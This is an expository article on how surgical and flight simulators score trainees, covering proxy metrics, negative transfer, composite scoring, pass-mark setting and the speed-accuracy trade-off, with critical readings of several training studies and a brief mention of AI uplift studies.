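# Exploiting simulator scores and learning simulator-specific habits

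## Simulator scores, transfer of training and proxies for skill

Surgeons and pilots do part of their training on simulators, which imitate an operation or a flight so that people can practise without endangering anyone. Many simulators also score the trainee. The score is a proxy for how the trainee will perform on a patient or in an aircraft, which an instructor cannot observe during the session, and it is sometimes a poor predictor of that performance.

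A trainee surgeon who repeats a virtual keyhole operation may get faster every week while still handling the instruments messily. *Towards best practice in developing motor skills*, a systematic review of training on virtual reality simulators, describes this as doing the task "quick and dirty". If trainees are scored only on completion time, a messy trainee can score as well as a skilled one, or even better.

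Simulator training can also teach a technique that causes problems in the real aircraft. For *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025) interviewed ten training experts, most of them from aviation. One recalled landing a heavy Boeing 737-900 in the simulator, where adding engine power seemed a useful way to avoid a hard touchdown after raising the nose too late. The expert later learned that if the real aircraft touches down with power above a certain limit and bounces, the system retracts the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing, and the aeroplane starts flying again.

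### What simulators record and what a pass is for

*Exploring trainee experiences in a structured virtual reality laparoscopic training programme* (Siddharth, Mastoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for practising keyhole surgery. It has a hard plastic casing shaped like an inflated abdomen, two instruments that give some sense of touch, and a monitor that shows virtual organs. After each of its 25 exercises, the trainee sees an overall score, a breakdown and advice on how to improve. Other simulators have no plastic body. In the one tested in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (Jacobsen, Ghidinelli and colleagues, 2026), the surgeon wears a headset, holds two controllers and screws a plate onto a virtual broken wrist. A flight simulator puts the trainee in a copy of a cockpit with a computer-generated view outside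 and, in the more expensive versions, a platform that moves. Airlines depend on flight simulators to train pilots for rare emergencies, which are too dangerous or expensive to practise in the air.

A *metric* is a quantity that a simulator or grader records and scores, such as time, tissue damage or *path length*, the total distance an instrument tip travels during a task. A surgical simulator already tracks the instruments to draw the picture, so scoring their movements adds little work. Automatic scoring also applies the same rules to everyone and frees up senior surgeons, whose limited time otherwise restricts how often a trainee can practise with feedback. In flight training, an instructor usually watches and judges as well, and the assessment depends less on the metrics.

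Some passing scores only unlock the next exercise. One trainee interviewed by Siddharth and colleagues described a robotic surgery simulator that required 90% on each exercise before the user moved on. Scores and simulator use can also affect career decisions. The 22 trainees in the programme in that study had their use of the machine reviewed at their annual progress meeting. *Evaluation of Laparoscopy Virtual Reality Training* notes that aviation uses simulation more formally, to maintain crew members' credentials.

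One trainee told Siddharth and colleagues, "Especially as surgeons, we tend to want to do well with the marks". In the focus groups of *Barriers and facilitators to deliberate practice using take-home laparoscopic simulators*, trainees prioritized whatever scored points at interviews or in end-of-year assessments, sometimes at the expense of their technical skill. These accounts are evidence of a motive to game a simulator, but they don't show anyone doing it.

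Where a pass mark exists, it is often a *proficiency benchmark*, a score that a trainee must reach to finish training, usually derived from experts' performance. To set the benchmarks in *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*, Deravi, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had five surgeons perform six virtual tasks twice after a warm-up. Each surgeon had performed more than 250 robotic operations. A trainee has to match the experts' average time, with outliers removed, and their median score. For a task that involves dissecting a blood vessel, that means finishing in 71 seconds or less and scoring at least 98 out of 100.

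### Proxies and transfer

All these numbers are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the skill or capability of interest. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, write that educators rarely care how well someone performs in a simulated environment and usually want to know how that person would do in real life. The trainees studied by Siddharth and colleagues raised their average score from about 396 to about 3,502 in three months, and those who practised more tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match). Better surgical skill would produce that pattern, but so would mere familiarity with the simulator, and more data from the same simulator cannot distinguish between the two.

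They could be told apart by measuring *transfer*, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. Transfer is positive when simulator practice improves performance in the real task, zero when it makes no difference, and *negative* when it makes performance worse than it would have been without the practice. This comparison is the hard part of measuring transfer because it requires a group that did not train on the simulator. Researchers have formulas for expressing the difference between the groups.

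Pennings and colleagues attribute negative transfer mainly to tasks that look the same but work differently. Trainees tend to reuse a learned response when tasks look alike. The response usually fits, but it does harm when the tasks differ in something essential. US investigators thought negative transfer might have contributed to the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001, after simulator training with an unrealistic scenario.

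Experimental proof of negative transfer is scarce, though. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies that dealt specifically with it, most of them in laboratory settings far from professional training, and the experts they interviewed agreed that people in their field seldom measure the effects of training. The pilot in the 737 story had acquired a habit that could do harm, but the story doesn't meet the definition of negative transfer because it includes no real landing that the habit made worse.

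### What a score can miss and what it can let in

Psychologists who study testing call the thing a test is meant to measure its construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, not of the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies last revised in 2014, take the same position. On this view, one can investigate whether 98 points on the vessel task show that a trainee is ready to assist with a real vessel, but the simulator itself is neither valid nor invalid.

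Messick named two ways such an interpretation can fail. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out an important part of the skill, as when an operation is judged only by how long it takes. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the skill affects the score. It can lower scores, as when a knowledge test demands so much reading that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as when a musician already knows the piece set for a sight-reading exam. Messick thought realistic simulations were especially prone to this because their rich settings contain many clues, some of which have nothing to do with the skill.

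Jacobsen and colleagues found that first-year trainees beat experienced surgeons on one of their simulator's 32 metrics, the distance between the screws and the fracture lines. The trainees averaged −403 points and the surgeons −681 (severe errors earn negative scores). A surgeon would normally feel a screw entering a fracture line, but the simulator gives no such sensation, and a misplaced screw does not loosen the virtual bone. The trainees also tended to place the plate further along the bone, which kept the screws clear of the fracture lines. The researchers dropped the metric as irrelevant to the skill being measured. Their explanation is persuasive, but they dropped the metric after seeing the results, and this slightly widened the gap between the groups' total scores. On the published averages, restoring the metric would shrink the gap from 63.5 points to about 53.

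A *simulator artifact* is a feature of the simulator or its scoring that has no counterpart in the real task. The knot-tying exercise that Deravi and colleagues studied has one. Most robotic surgeons begin a surgeon's knot by wrapping the thread twice around the instrument tip, but the virtual thread kept slipping off, and the software sometimes failed to register a finished knot. Four of the ten expert attempts scored zero, and the experts sometimes used unconventional strategies that suited the simulator better than they suited surgery. Their median of 54 points became the benchmark, so a novice who trains to reach it is partly learning to cope with unrealistic thread. Deravi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that knot tying may need a software fix or practice outside virtual reality.

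In a study by Deravi and colleagues, two of 16 medical students met both benchmarks for the vessel task on their first attempt, and one did so on another dissection task. The researchers suggest that the instructors, who knew how the manufacturer scored the tasks, may have coached the students towards high marks on the vessel task. They also concede that success on these tasks may not fully reflect the skills that robotic surgery requires.

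One has to look at the performance itself to find out how somebody reached a score. Testing specialists call this evidence about *response processes*. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards* give the example of checking whether people taking a mathematical reasoning test reason about the problems or apply a routine that happens to fit those particular items. Researchers can question people afterwards, ask them to think aloud, or study eye movements, response times and successive drafts. The *Standards* extend the idea to graders, who may be responding to handwriting when they should be judging content.

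Researchers use the term loosely. Zumbo, Maddox and Care report no consensus among assessment researchers even on what response-process data consist of. Jacobsen and colleagues counted standardised instructions, a uniform setting and automatic data capture as response-process evidence. Those measures make the recording fair but don't show what the surgeons were trying to do. The videos that helped explain the odd screw metric come closer to showing that. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, a study of how doctors sort trauma patients, instead analysed what users did during the simulation.

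### Gaming, misdirected effort and absorbed habits

Two maxims describe how proxies fail when people use them for control or decision-making. The economist Charles Goodhart, in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* (1975), observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised the idea in a 1997 article on university audit, as McIntyre (2000) records: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell's work in the 1970s on evaluating social programmes, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

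A proxy can fail without the cheating that Campbell's version suggests, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) show in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their simplest model, a score is true skill plus random noise, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. If skill and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a trainee who scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in skill. Requiring repeated passes reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't screen out a trick that works every time. The older Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery curriculum, for example, asks for two consecutive passes and then ten more on some tasks.

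The general term for such tricks is *score exploitation*, which means raising a score without raising the skill it stands for. The term covers very different people, since some do this knowingly and others don't realize they are doing it.

A trainee games the score by making a move for the points while knowing that it does nothing for the skill. Proving this requires evidence of what the trainee knew and intended. An interview or a think-aloud recording could provide that evidence. Logs could provide it less directly, by showing that the trainee makes the move only when the score counts. The knot-tying surgeons are a suggestive case, since they surely knew how to tie a knot. However, Deravi and colleagues did not report asking them why they changed technique, and few would call it cheating to work around a faulty program to get a knot accepted.

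Many trainees presumably believe the score. If the simulator displays time and path length, they can reasonably conclude that good surgeons are quick and economical, and work hard at both. An experimenter could test whether this effort is misdirected by randomly assigning trainees to groups that get different feedback, then having surgeons who don't know the groupings rate qualities the simulator doesn't measure, such as gentleness. If scores rose while ratings stayed flat, the effort was misdirected. The experimenter would still have to ask trainees what they thought good performance was to show that the effort was sincere. Telling sincere trainees what the score omits should also change how they practise, but it shouldn't affect those gaming the score, because they already know.

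Trainees can pick up habits from an unrealistic simulation even when nobody scores them. A medical expert told Pennings and colleagues about an emergency drug that is very hard to dissolve. Preparing a dose takes about 15 ampoules and several people, but trainees had practised with plain salt solution, which one person could prepare in time. In a real emergency, one person could not prepare the drug alone. The best evidence for such a habit is an error that matches the specific way in which the training was unrealistic. The error should appear in the real task or on a more realistic device, be more common among people who trained that way than among those who did not, and persist when nobody is keeping score.

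A recording of a fast, rough virtual operation is consistent with any of these explanations, and the remedy depends on which is true. Better metrics would redirect a trainee who is sincerely trying to learn, but they might only give a trainee who is gaming the score new metrics to exploit. They would not fix simulated thread that behaves unlike real surgical thread.

### The same question in studies of AI

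An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI chatbots. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. The grades in such studies are also proxies for skill, so they can include a *false pass*, a passing grade given to someone who lacks the capability being tested.

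## How surgical simulators turn movement into a score

A surgical simulator records where the instruments are at each moment. Software computes metrics from that record and combines them into one number using a formula, and whoever runs the training sets the passing score. Each stage involves choices that the trainee never sees. Jacobsen and colleagues complain that the makers of many commercial simulators define the metrics themselves and don't make clear how they arrived at them.

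### From sensor readings to metrics

Singh, Bible and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Smoothness Metrics for Cannulation Skill Assessment*, describe the early stages for a simulator that teaches clinicians to put a dialysis needle into a blood vessel. A sensor inside the needle records its position 100 times a second, and software works out from the needle's shape where the tip must be. The software ignores everything before the tip breaks the skin, so that every attempt starts from the same point. Path length is then the sum of the straight-line distances between successive positions of the tip:

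L = Σ √[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² + (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)²]

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the position at reading i. A needle that wanders has a longer path than one that goes straight in, but sensor noise also adds length. If the recorded position of a motionless needle jumped by 0.06 mm at every reading, the needle would appear to travel 6 mm every second.

Engineers smooth the readings to remove this noise, but smoothing can also remove real hesitations. Singh and colleagues tried smoothing over windows from 5 readings (a twentieth of a second) to 201 (two seconds). The window length changed the values of their smoothness metrics. One of these metrics depends on how abruptly acceleration changes, so it magnifies small errors in position. The metrics also agreed less well with experts' ratings of the clinicians when the window was shortest.

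Simulators also define their measures differently, so path lengths from different machines can't be compared directly. *Training benchmarks based on validated composite scores for the RobotiX robot-assisted surgery* (Leijte, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists the definitions used by the RobotiX, a simulator for robotic surgery. The RobotiX measures path length at the joint behind the instrument's jaws, not at the tips, and counts any continuous travel of 3 mm or more as one movement.

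Some simulators convert path length into economy of movement, which Giannotti, Patrizi and colleagues (2013), in *Play to Become a Surgeon*, define for a keyhole surgery simulator as:

economy of movement = (ideal path length ÷ actual path length) × 100%

If the ideal route is 20 cm and the instrument travels 50 cm, economy is 40%. The junior residents in that study started with a median of about 37% for the right hand on a task of touching coloured balls, so the instrument travelled roughly 2.7 times the ideal distance. On a harder task, digging balls out of virtual jelly with both hands, they scored about 23%. The percentage depends on the ideal path set in the software, so a detour around a delicate structure lowers it unless the ideal path includes the same detour.

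Measuring tissue safety takes more interpretation than measuring distance. In the same simulator's virtual gallbladder removal, one metric counts perforations. Another, safe cautery, is the percentage of burning time that the trainee spends at a safe distance from the structures at risk, defined as more than 5 mm from the biliary system and more than 15 mm from the clip. This percentage can rise without the danger going down. A trainee who burns tissue for ten seconds, six of them at a safe distance, scores 60%. Ten more seconds of needless burning at a safe distance would raise the score to 80%, with the same four dangerous seconds. The formula allows this, although it would take more time and might lower the simulator's other cautery metric, and Giannotti and colleagues don't report anyone doing it.

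### Combining the metrics

Seconds, millimetres and perforations cannot be added together directly, but each can first be expressed as a distance from the group's average. *HoloPointer*, a study of a pointing aid for keyhole surgery training, uses the standard formula z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the trainee's result, μ the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. Someone one standard deviation slower than average gets a 1 for time, whatever the units. The researchers then added the z-scores for blood loss, missing or fatal clips, and time with instruments out of sight into a single error total. Under this method, the same operation would earn a different score in a stronger group, and an unusually long time with instruments out of sight counts as much as an equally unusual loss of blood.

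Jacobsen and colleagues used fixed scales instead for their virtual wrist operation. An international panel of surgeons agreed, over four rounds, on the best value for each metric and the point at which a deviation became an error. Some metrics are all or nothing, worth 0 or 100 points. Others run from 100 down to well below zero. The total is the plain average:

total = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₃₂) ÷ 32

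After the researchers dropped the reversed screw metric, they averaged the remaining 31. The formula gives every metric the same weight, but those that can go far below zero have much more influence on the score. Based on the published averages, about 45% of the gap between surgeons and novices comes from two metrics, both of which measure drilling or placing screws too far through the back of the bone. Lining up the fragments properly, which all the surgeons but only a quarter of the novices did, contributes only 2.4 points because the lowest possible mark for it is zero. Heavy penalties for drilling too deep may be sensible, but they are still a form of weighting.

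The virtual tasks in the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery curriculum, for which Deravi and colleagues set benchmarks, use subtraction:

total = efficiency − penalties

Efficiency covers time and economy of motion, and penalties cover task-specific errors. A trainee can therefore make up for an error in the total score by moving more economically. In the researchers' experience, most people earn full marks for time however slowly they work, so the benchmarks include a separate time limit.

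Other simulators have published weights. The robotic simulator used in *Developing cognitive workload and performance evaluation models using functional brain network analysis* gave time, economy of motion, instrument collisions, instruments out of view and dropped objects a weight of 17.54 each. Excessive force had half that weight, 8.77.

An invented example shows how much such choices matter. Two trainees perform the same virtual operation, one carefully and one roughly, and the simulator scores each of them out of 100 on three metrics.

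| Invented example | Time | Path length | Tissue safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful run | 60 | 65 | 95 | 73.3 |
| Rough run | 95 | 90 | 50 | 78.3 |

The rough run wins by five points. If tissue safety had half the weight of each of the other metrics, just as force had half the weight of time in the robotic simulator, the rough run would win by 15 points, 84 to 69. If time and path length kept equal weights, the careful run would win only if tissue safety had more than 40% of the total weight.

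Setting a minimum score is more direct. If every trainee must score at least 80 on tissue safety, the rough run fails, however fast it was, and the careful run passes. Examiners call the plain average *compensatory scoring* because strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Requiring a pass in every part is called *conjunctive scoring*. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that many healthcare educators believe strongly in the conjunctive rule, but that compensatory scores tend to be more reliable. This makes sense because, with compensatory scoring, one unlucky result can't fail a candidate whose other results are good.

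The effect of a minimum depends on how strict it is. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 surgical trainees took an exam with eight stations. Nine passed on the total score alone, and the same number passed when the examiners also required a pass on at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so requiring a pass on every station would have failed the other 12. A simulator designer would probably want minimums only for errors that can seriously hurt a patient. Even then, a minimum of 80 gives a trainee no reason to improve from 80 to 95, and it works only as well as the safety metric it is based on.

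### Setting the pass mark

*Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018) explains a common way to choose a pass mark, the contrasting groups' method. Researchers test novices, who ought to fail, and experts, who ought to pass. They draw a bell curve for each group's scores and put the pass mark where the curves cross. Novices who score above the mark are counted as false positives and experts who score below it as false negatives, though a novice's pass is only false if that novice really lacks the skill. Trainers who worry more about passing an unsafe surgeon than about failing a safe one can raise the mark.

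Counting the people on the wrong side of the pass mark can be misleading when groups are small. Jørgensen and colleagues reanalysed one study in which none of ten novices passed. The novices' scores varied so widely that a bell curve fitted to them put 19% of such novices above the mark. But that estimate relies on the same ten people and assumes that their scores follow a bell curve.

The wrist simulator looks very good by this method. Jacobsen and colleagues tested 12 first-year orthopaedic residents and 11 surgeons who had each performed or supervised at least 75 of the real operations. None had used the simulator before, and each did one virtual operation after a warm-up of about 21 minutes. The surgeons averaged 61.9 points and the residents −1.6. The two groups' score curves crossed at 34.0, and every resident scored below that point and every surgeon above it. Curves reconstructed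 from the published confidence intervals imply that about 2% of residents would pass and about 1% of surgeons would fail.

The individual metrics separated the surgeons from the residents much less well than the total did. The surgeons were clearly better on nine of the 32 metrics, including fragment alignment, screw order and how closely the plate sat against the bone. The two groups did not clearly differ on 22, and the residents were better only on the screw metric that the researchers dropped.

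The surgeons took 29 minutes on average and the residents 36, but with only 23 people that gap could easily be chance. The surgeons also took more X-ray images, 86 against 64, which could be chance too. The simulator recorded time and the number of images but left both out of the total score. Jacobsen and colleagues defend this, arguing that a surgeon can be quick but unsafe, or quick because of a skipped step, and that quality should come before speed.

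The score would probably not separate a new group so perfectly, because the researchers chose which metric to drop, set the pass mark and checked it on the same 23 people. They also made 32 comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Even if the groups had not differed, one or two comparisons would have looked significant by chance. The reversed screw metric could be one of those, although the missing sense of touch is a plausible cause. The researchers expect that surgeons who had practised on the machine would score higher, which would raise the pass mark.

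Other tests separate novices from experienced practitioners less cleanly. At the pass mark in *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture*, 22 of 73 novices passed and 5 of 19 experienced physicians failed.

The RobotiX study had a similar problem, partly because of how the researchers built the composite. Leijte and colleagues tested 27 medical students, 21 doctors with keyhole experience and 13 with robotic experience on two tasks. Each composite included only the metrics on which the robotic group did significantly better than the students. For a task that involved freeing, sealing and cutting a blood vessel, those were total time and the number of right-hand movements. The composite left out injuries to the vessel because both groups averaged 0.2. A trainee could therefore cut the vessel in the wrong place and be penalized only for the time the mistake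 took.

The researchers then showed that the composite separated the groups, which was almost certain because they had chosen its components for that purpose. Even so, based on the bell curves, 39% of novices would be expected to pass the vessel task and 46% the other task, an exercise in turning the instruments' wrists. Leijte and colleagues judged these pass marks unfit for assessing novices and offered stricter benchmarks based on the robotic group's scores, which only 7% of the students met on each task. One benchmark was to finish the wrist exercise in 78 seconds, though the robotic group itself had averaged 114. The researchers worried that demanding so much speed would draw trainees' attention away from skill and caution. They thought a limit of about 105 seconds, taken from an earlier study, might suit trainees better, but did not test it.

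Deravi and colleagues took their benchmarks directly from experts and used novices as a check. They reasoned that if a novice reached expert level on the first attempt, the task might be badly designed or the benchmark too lenient. Three students did so, and none of them reported any experience with the simulator. Most of the tasks were much harder for beginners. On one that involved moving rings between towers, the students' median score was 1 and the experts' was 94.

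On the vessel task, a quarter of the students scored a perfect 100 at the first attempt, but only two met both the score benchmark and the time limit. Several of these novices therefore failed only because they were too slow.

### What separating experts from novices proves

As is usual in this field, all these studies rely on evidence that people with more experience score higher. Cook and Hatala report that 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment compared more and less experienced groups, and 138 of those offered no other evidence of validity.

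They consider it weak evidence because experts differ from novices in many ways. If a test meant to measure suturing actually measured only sterile technique, senior doctors would still beat medical students, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the test measured suturing well. Age would also have separated the groups in the wrist study fairly well, since the residents' median age was 29 and the surgeons' was 40.

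Cook and Hatala consider a failure to separate the groups more informative, because surgeons should do better on a test of surgical skill. But such a failure doesn't necessarily mean the metric is worthless. On the RobotiX vessel task, the robotic group's instruments moved an average of 19 mm while out of view, compared with 0 mm for the students' instruments. Leijte and colleagues think the experienced operators knew where their instruments were, reacted by instinct when one left the picture and paid no attention to the metric. They add that simulators warn trainees about the slightest error and so may teach more care than an easy task needs.

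This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers don't report asking the operators about it. Some participants also had trouble adjusting the simulator's viewer, which may have affected what they could see. If the guess is right, keeping instruments in view could still be a good rule for beginners, who don't yet have that awareness. The reversed screw metric in the wrist study was instead caused by a cue missing from the simulator. Dropping every metric on which experts do badly treats these cases alike and makes the finished score look more valid than it is.

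Experience is only a proxy for skill. Singh and colleagues tested this with 52 clinicians who had 0 to 38 years of experience with dialysis needles. They compared the movement metrics with three indicators of skill: years of experience, experts' ratings, and the share of time that the needle stayed correctly in the vessel after first reaching it. On average, the statistical models accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in years of experience, 8% in the ratings and 25% in the needle measure.

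The comparison somewhat favors the needle measure. It was calculated for every attempt, while the raters gave each clinician one overall rating. Its formula also includes time, which was one of the movement metrics. In addition, inserting a needle is simpler than surgery, where experience may matter more. Still, if researchers had divided these clinicians into veterans and beginners, they would have learned very little about who could place a needle well.

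A metric can also become less reliable when trainees practise to improve it. Suppose that expert surgeons have shorter instrument paths than novices because they recognise the anatomy, plan the next step and rarely need a second try. A novice who is told to shorten the path can learn to do those things, or can pass closer to a blood vessel and tug at tissue instead of repositioning the instrument. Both shorten the path, but in the second case the shorter path no longer indicates skill, which is the kind of breakdown that Goodhart described.

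An expert-novice comparison can't detect this. The participants in the wrist and RobotiX studies were new to the simulators and had no chance to work out what raised the score. To find out whether a metric is a good target, researchers have to let people practise for it, as some have done with speed, and then examine what the metric leaves out of the performance.

### Scores from machine learning

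With machine learning, researchers don't have to choose the formula by hand. They give an algorithm recordings of movement, force or video, with a label for each performance, and the algorithm finds the patterns that best predict the label. *Automated and Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Derived Performance Assessment in Surgical Simulation* (Khalifa, Tahhan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies of automated scoring, most of which used this approach. Reported accuracies are high. One set of models reached 97–99% on virtual keyhole surgery, and another model told experts from novices with 92% accuracy on a virtual brain tumour operation.

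These figures measure agreement with the labels. If the labels are "expert" and "novice", even a highly accurate algorithm has the same weakness as any other expert-novice comparison, and it may be harder to tell which differences between the groups it uses. Anyone who builds a tutor on such an algorithm also has to decide which of its measurements to teach. A high accuracy figure can also overstate how closely an algorithm matches human ratings. A system for analysing videos of bowel surgery was 91% accurate, but its results correlated only moderately with manual scores of how efficiently the surgeons worked (0.54, where 1 would be perfect).

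Khalifa and colleagues are enthusiastic about the technology, but the evidence they collected is weaker than their enthusiasm suggests. Many of the studies used small samples from a single centre, such as 22 neurosurgeons or 46 medical students, which can inflate accuracy. Few tested the algorithm at another institution or checked whether it gave the same person similar scores on repeated attempts. Performance also varied with the task. One video system reached 93% agreement when trainees moved pegs and 80% when they dropped beans into a container. The review is also untidy, since its table labels one of the 29 studies a "non-AI study".

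Accurate scoring doesn't guarantee that trainees will learn from the scores. Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and Kuchenbecker in which trainees received automated ratings of their robotic peg transfers. The feedback made no significant difference to their performance.

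## What trainees learn when they practise for speed and short movements

Trainees also use a simulator's score to decide what to work on, and many simulators give higher scores for speed and short instrument paths. Good surgeons tend to achieve both, but anyone can finish sooner by taking less care. People tend to be less precise when they do a given task faster, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*.

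The psychologist Paul Fitts put numbers on one version of it in 1954. He found that the time people need to reach a target depends on its distance, D, and its width, W:

time = a + b × log₂(2D ÷ W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the equipment. For a target 16 cm away and 4 cm wide, the logarithm is 3. If the target shrinks to 2 cm, the logarithm becomes 4 and the movement takes b longer. Someone who doesn't take that extra time will miss more often.

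Practice lets a trainee work faster without making more errors, or make fewer errors without slowing down. Suppose a trainee's errors equal 120 divided by the number of seconds she takes, so she makes two errors in 60 seconds or four in 30. After a month of practice the 120 has dropped to 60, so she can make one error in 60 seconds or two in 30. If she took 60 seconds before, a timer would show no progress in the first case and a halving of her time in the second. A trainee who had learned nothing could also halve her time by accepting four errors instead of two.

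A visible timer therefore probably pushes trainees towards speed, because they can see every second they save but may not see the damage they do. Batmaz, de Mathelin and Dresp-Langley (2016), in *Getting nowhere fast*, note that experimenters can shift people's balance between speed and precision by rewarding one or the other, or by setting deadlines. A timer with a target time works a little like a reward for speed and a little like a deadline. The effect of a visible timer is inferred from general research on the trade-off, since neither Batmaz and colleagues nor the trials below compared trainees who could see a clock with trainees who could not.

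### Four novices and a foam cube

In their own experiment, Batmaz and colleagues asked four people with no experience of this kind of work to move a foam cube around a board with Lego obstacles, to five targets in order and then back to the start, as precisely and quickly as possible. Participants used barbecue tongs for half of the runs and wore a surgical glove for the other half. They sometimes watched their hands directly and sometimes on a screen, as a keyhole surgeon must. Each person did ten runs of all 12 combinations of conditions in each of eight sessions, for a total of 3,840 runs. A computer timed every run and counted how many pixels of the cube lay outside the centre of the targets. Participants got no feedback on their performance during training.

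All four people got faster. Between the first and last sessions, the average time per run fell by about 30%, from 9.5 seconds to 6.6, and the average number of off-target pixels fell by about 17%, from 900 to 745. Results differed widely between people.

| Participant | Average time per run | Average off-target pixels | Precision when watching the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 s | 503 | Improved with training |
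| 2 | 8.2 s | 1,065 | Got worse |
| 3 | 6.0 s | 938 | Uneven, but better by the end |
| 4 | 5.5 s | 950 | Unstable throughout |

The trainee who started slowest was the most precise from the beginning and the only one who became reliably more precise when watching the screen. Batmaz and colleagues conclude that starting as fast as possible harms novices' later precision. They want trainers to ask for precision first and add time limits once a trainee is precise enough.

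This experiment is weak evidence for that advice, though the advice may be good. The second-slowest participant was the least precise of the four, which would be surprising if starting slowly were what made people precise. The researchers also didn't tell anyone to start fast or slow, or ask participants about their strategies. They inferred the strategies from the results, so participant 1 may simply have been careful and steady-handed. She was also still slow at the end, working at about participant 2's starting speed, and some of her precision may have come from taking longer.

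With 960 runs per person, we can be confident that these four people differed from one another, but we can learn very little from four people about how most trainees behave.

Participant 4 shows that a trainee can get faster with little gain in precision. After the eighth session, when all the participants were shown their learning curves for time and precision, he asked to do 12 more to see whether he could improve further. He got faster still, but his precision on the screen hardly changed over the 20 sessions. Batmaz and colleagues describe this sort of progress as getting faster without getting better. That is a little harsh, because doing equally precise work in less time is a gain in skill. Whether speed is a good use of that skill depends on the task, and in surgery it often isn't. His times alone would have made him look like an excellent trainee. He wasn't chasing a score in the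 first eight sessions, because he couldn't see one, but seeing his results may have influenced how he approached the extra 12.

### Time goals and motion goals

In a trial described in an abstract for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, Dimitrios Stefanidis and colleagues randomly assigned novices learning keyhole suturing to one of three goals. One group trained until they were as fast as experts, another until their path length and smoothness matched experts', and a third until they met both standards. The trial's registry entry, Wake Forest University's *Do Motion Metrics Lead to Improved Skill Acquisition on Simulators?*, gives the speed goal as under 70 seconds on two attempts in a row. The motion goals were a path length of 6,700, presumably in millimetres, and a smoothness score of 560. All three groups also had to suture without errors.

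Thirty of the 42 novices included in the results reached their goal. They then operated on a live pig, and 26 of them did so again three months later without any practice in between. An expert who didn't know which group they belonged to rated them and counted accidental injuries to nearby structures.

| Training goal | Average repetitions to reach it | Injuries right after training | Injuries three months later |
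|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 66 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Motion | 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Speed and motion | 196 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Right after training, the speed group caused more than four times as many injuries as the group with both goals (p = 0.02), as one would expect if training for speed makes people careless. Three months later, the speed group caused fewer injuries than the other group, although this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). The groups did not clearly differ on the expert's overall rating, operating time or knot errors in either test.

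Several things other than the speed goal could explain the first result. The speed group had done only about a third as many repetitions as the group with both goals, so they may have injured more tissue because they had practised less. The 12 novices who never reached their goal did not take the test. If more of them came from the groups with the harder goals, the people left in those groups would have been unusually able. Stefanidis and colleagues also compared four outcomes at two points in time. If the groups had been identical and the outcomes independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been about one in three.

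Carelessness that comes from training for speed might also fade once the training stops, which would explain part of the reversal. It would not explain why the group with both goals went from the fewest injuries to the most. Stefanidis and colleagues recommended against adding motion goals because they were not worth the extra training, which seems right on their evidence. The trial does not settle whether speed goals make trainees careless.

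Other researchers have set time goals for all trainees and then looked at what else changed. In *Does practice make perfect?*, von Bechtolsheim, Petzsch and colleagues (2023) trained 56 medical students on four keyhole tasks in a physical box trainer. To pass, a student had to beat a time limit, such as 120 seconds for moving pegs, twice in a row. At least two experienced surgeons were always present to give feedback, and they concentrated on safety, including keeping the instruments in view and avoiding wide movements.

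By the end, the students took less than half as long on three of the tasks and almost exactly half as long on the fourth. Instrument paths became much shorter for both hands. In suturing, the dominant hand's path fell from about 9.6 metres to 4.0. The share of time with an instrument out of view did not improve significantly on any task, even though the surgeons had coached the students on this. On the balloon-cutting task, it rose from 10.7% to 11.6%. The space that the instruments swept through shrank significantly on only one task.

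The out-of-view measure is a percentage of a total time that was shrinking, which complicates the apparent conclusion that trainees learned what the pass mark rewarded and ignored the rest. Multiplying the average percentages by the average times suggests that the time instruments spent out of view fell from roughly 45 seconds to 24 in the balloon task and from roughly 24 seconds to 6 in the peg task. The students therefore became safer, partly because they became faster, if the danger to a patient depends on how long an unseen instrument is moving, but they may not have improved at all if it depends on how carefully the surgeon moves.

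The study also had no group with a different pass mark, so the time limits may not have affected the result. Von Bechtolsheim and colleagues suggest that precision may just take longer to learn than efficiency.

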